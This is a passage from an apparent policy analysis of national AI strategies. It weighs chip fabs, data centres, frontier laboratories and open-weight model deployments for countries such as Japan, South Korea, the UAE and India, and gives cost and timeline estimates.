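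Japan belongs in this group for its equipment and materials, but Rapidus is much closer to a newcomer. Money spent keeping Tokyo Electron ahead is more likely to be useful by 2030 than money spent on Rapidus. Rapidus could still be worthwhile if AI advances slowly and customers want an alternative to TSMC. South Korea has the best combination, with leading memory companies and a team that has trained a large model from scratch. It should expand memory production first, because AI developers everywhere need memory chips and SK Hynix and Samsung already know how to make them.

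Countries rich in capital and energy can build data centres sooner than they can build a laboratory or a fab. The UAE could open a large data centre in about 22 months. If it started in January 2027, it would have 14 months of use before January 2030 and just over 11 years before January 2040, an average of about six years across the two dates. It would have to keep replacing the chips, which it could do only while the United States allowed the sales.

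Such a country should use its electricity to secure better terms. In Rhodium Group's "Winning" scenario, the United States and its partners exchange cheap power for access to computing and other AI technology. A host could ask for a guaranteed share of each data centre's chips for its own use, and for early delivery of replacements. It could then add a laboratory without paying for a separate data centre. A fab would suit it less well, because money and energy cannot quickly replace experienced engineers. It might do better to invest in an established company's fab abroad in return for priority when chips are scarce.

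Countries with neither advantage should not build a frontier laboratory or an advanced fab alone. They can instead run stored open-weight models on a modest number of chips and train people to use them, which would cost a small state around $700 million over four years. A system working by January 2028 would provide two years of use before the early date or twelve before the late one, for an expected seven years. Those years would be worth less than seven years at the frontier but would cost a tiny fraction as much.

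Larger countries in this group have more options if AI spreads slowly. India's 28nm fab, for example, could supply chips for cars and industrial machines that use AI. Smaller countries could contribute money or researchers to a joint laboratory in exchange for rights to its models. They should settle those rights before they pay, because a small member will have little influence over the project afterwards.
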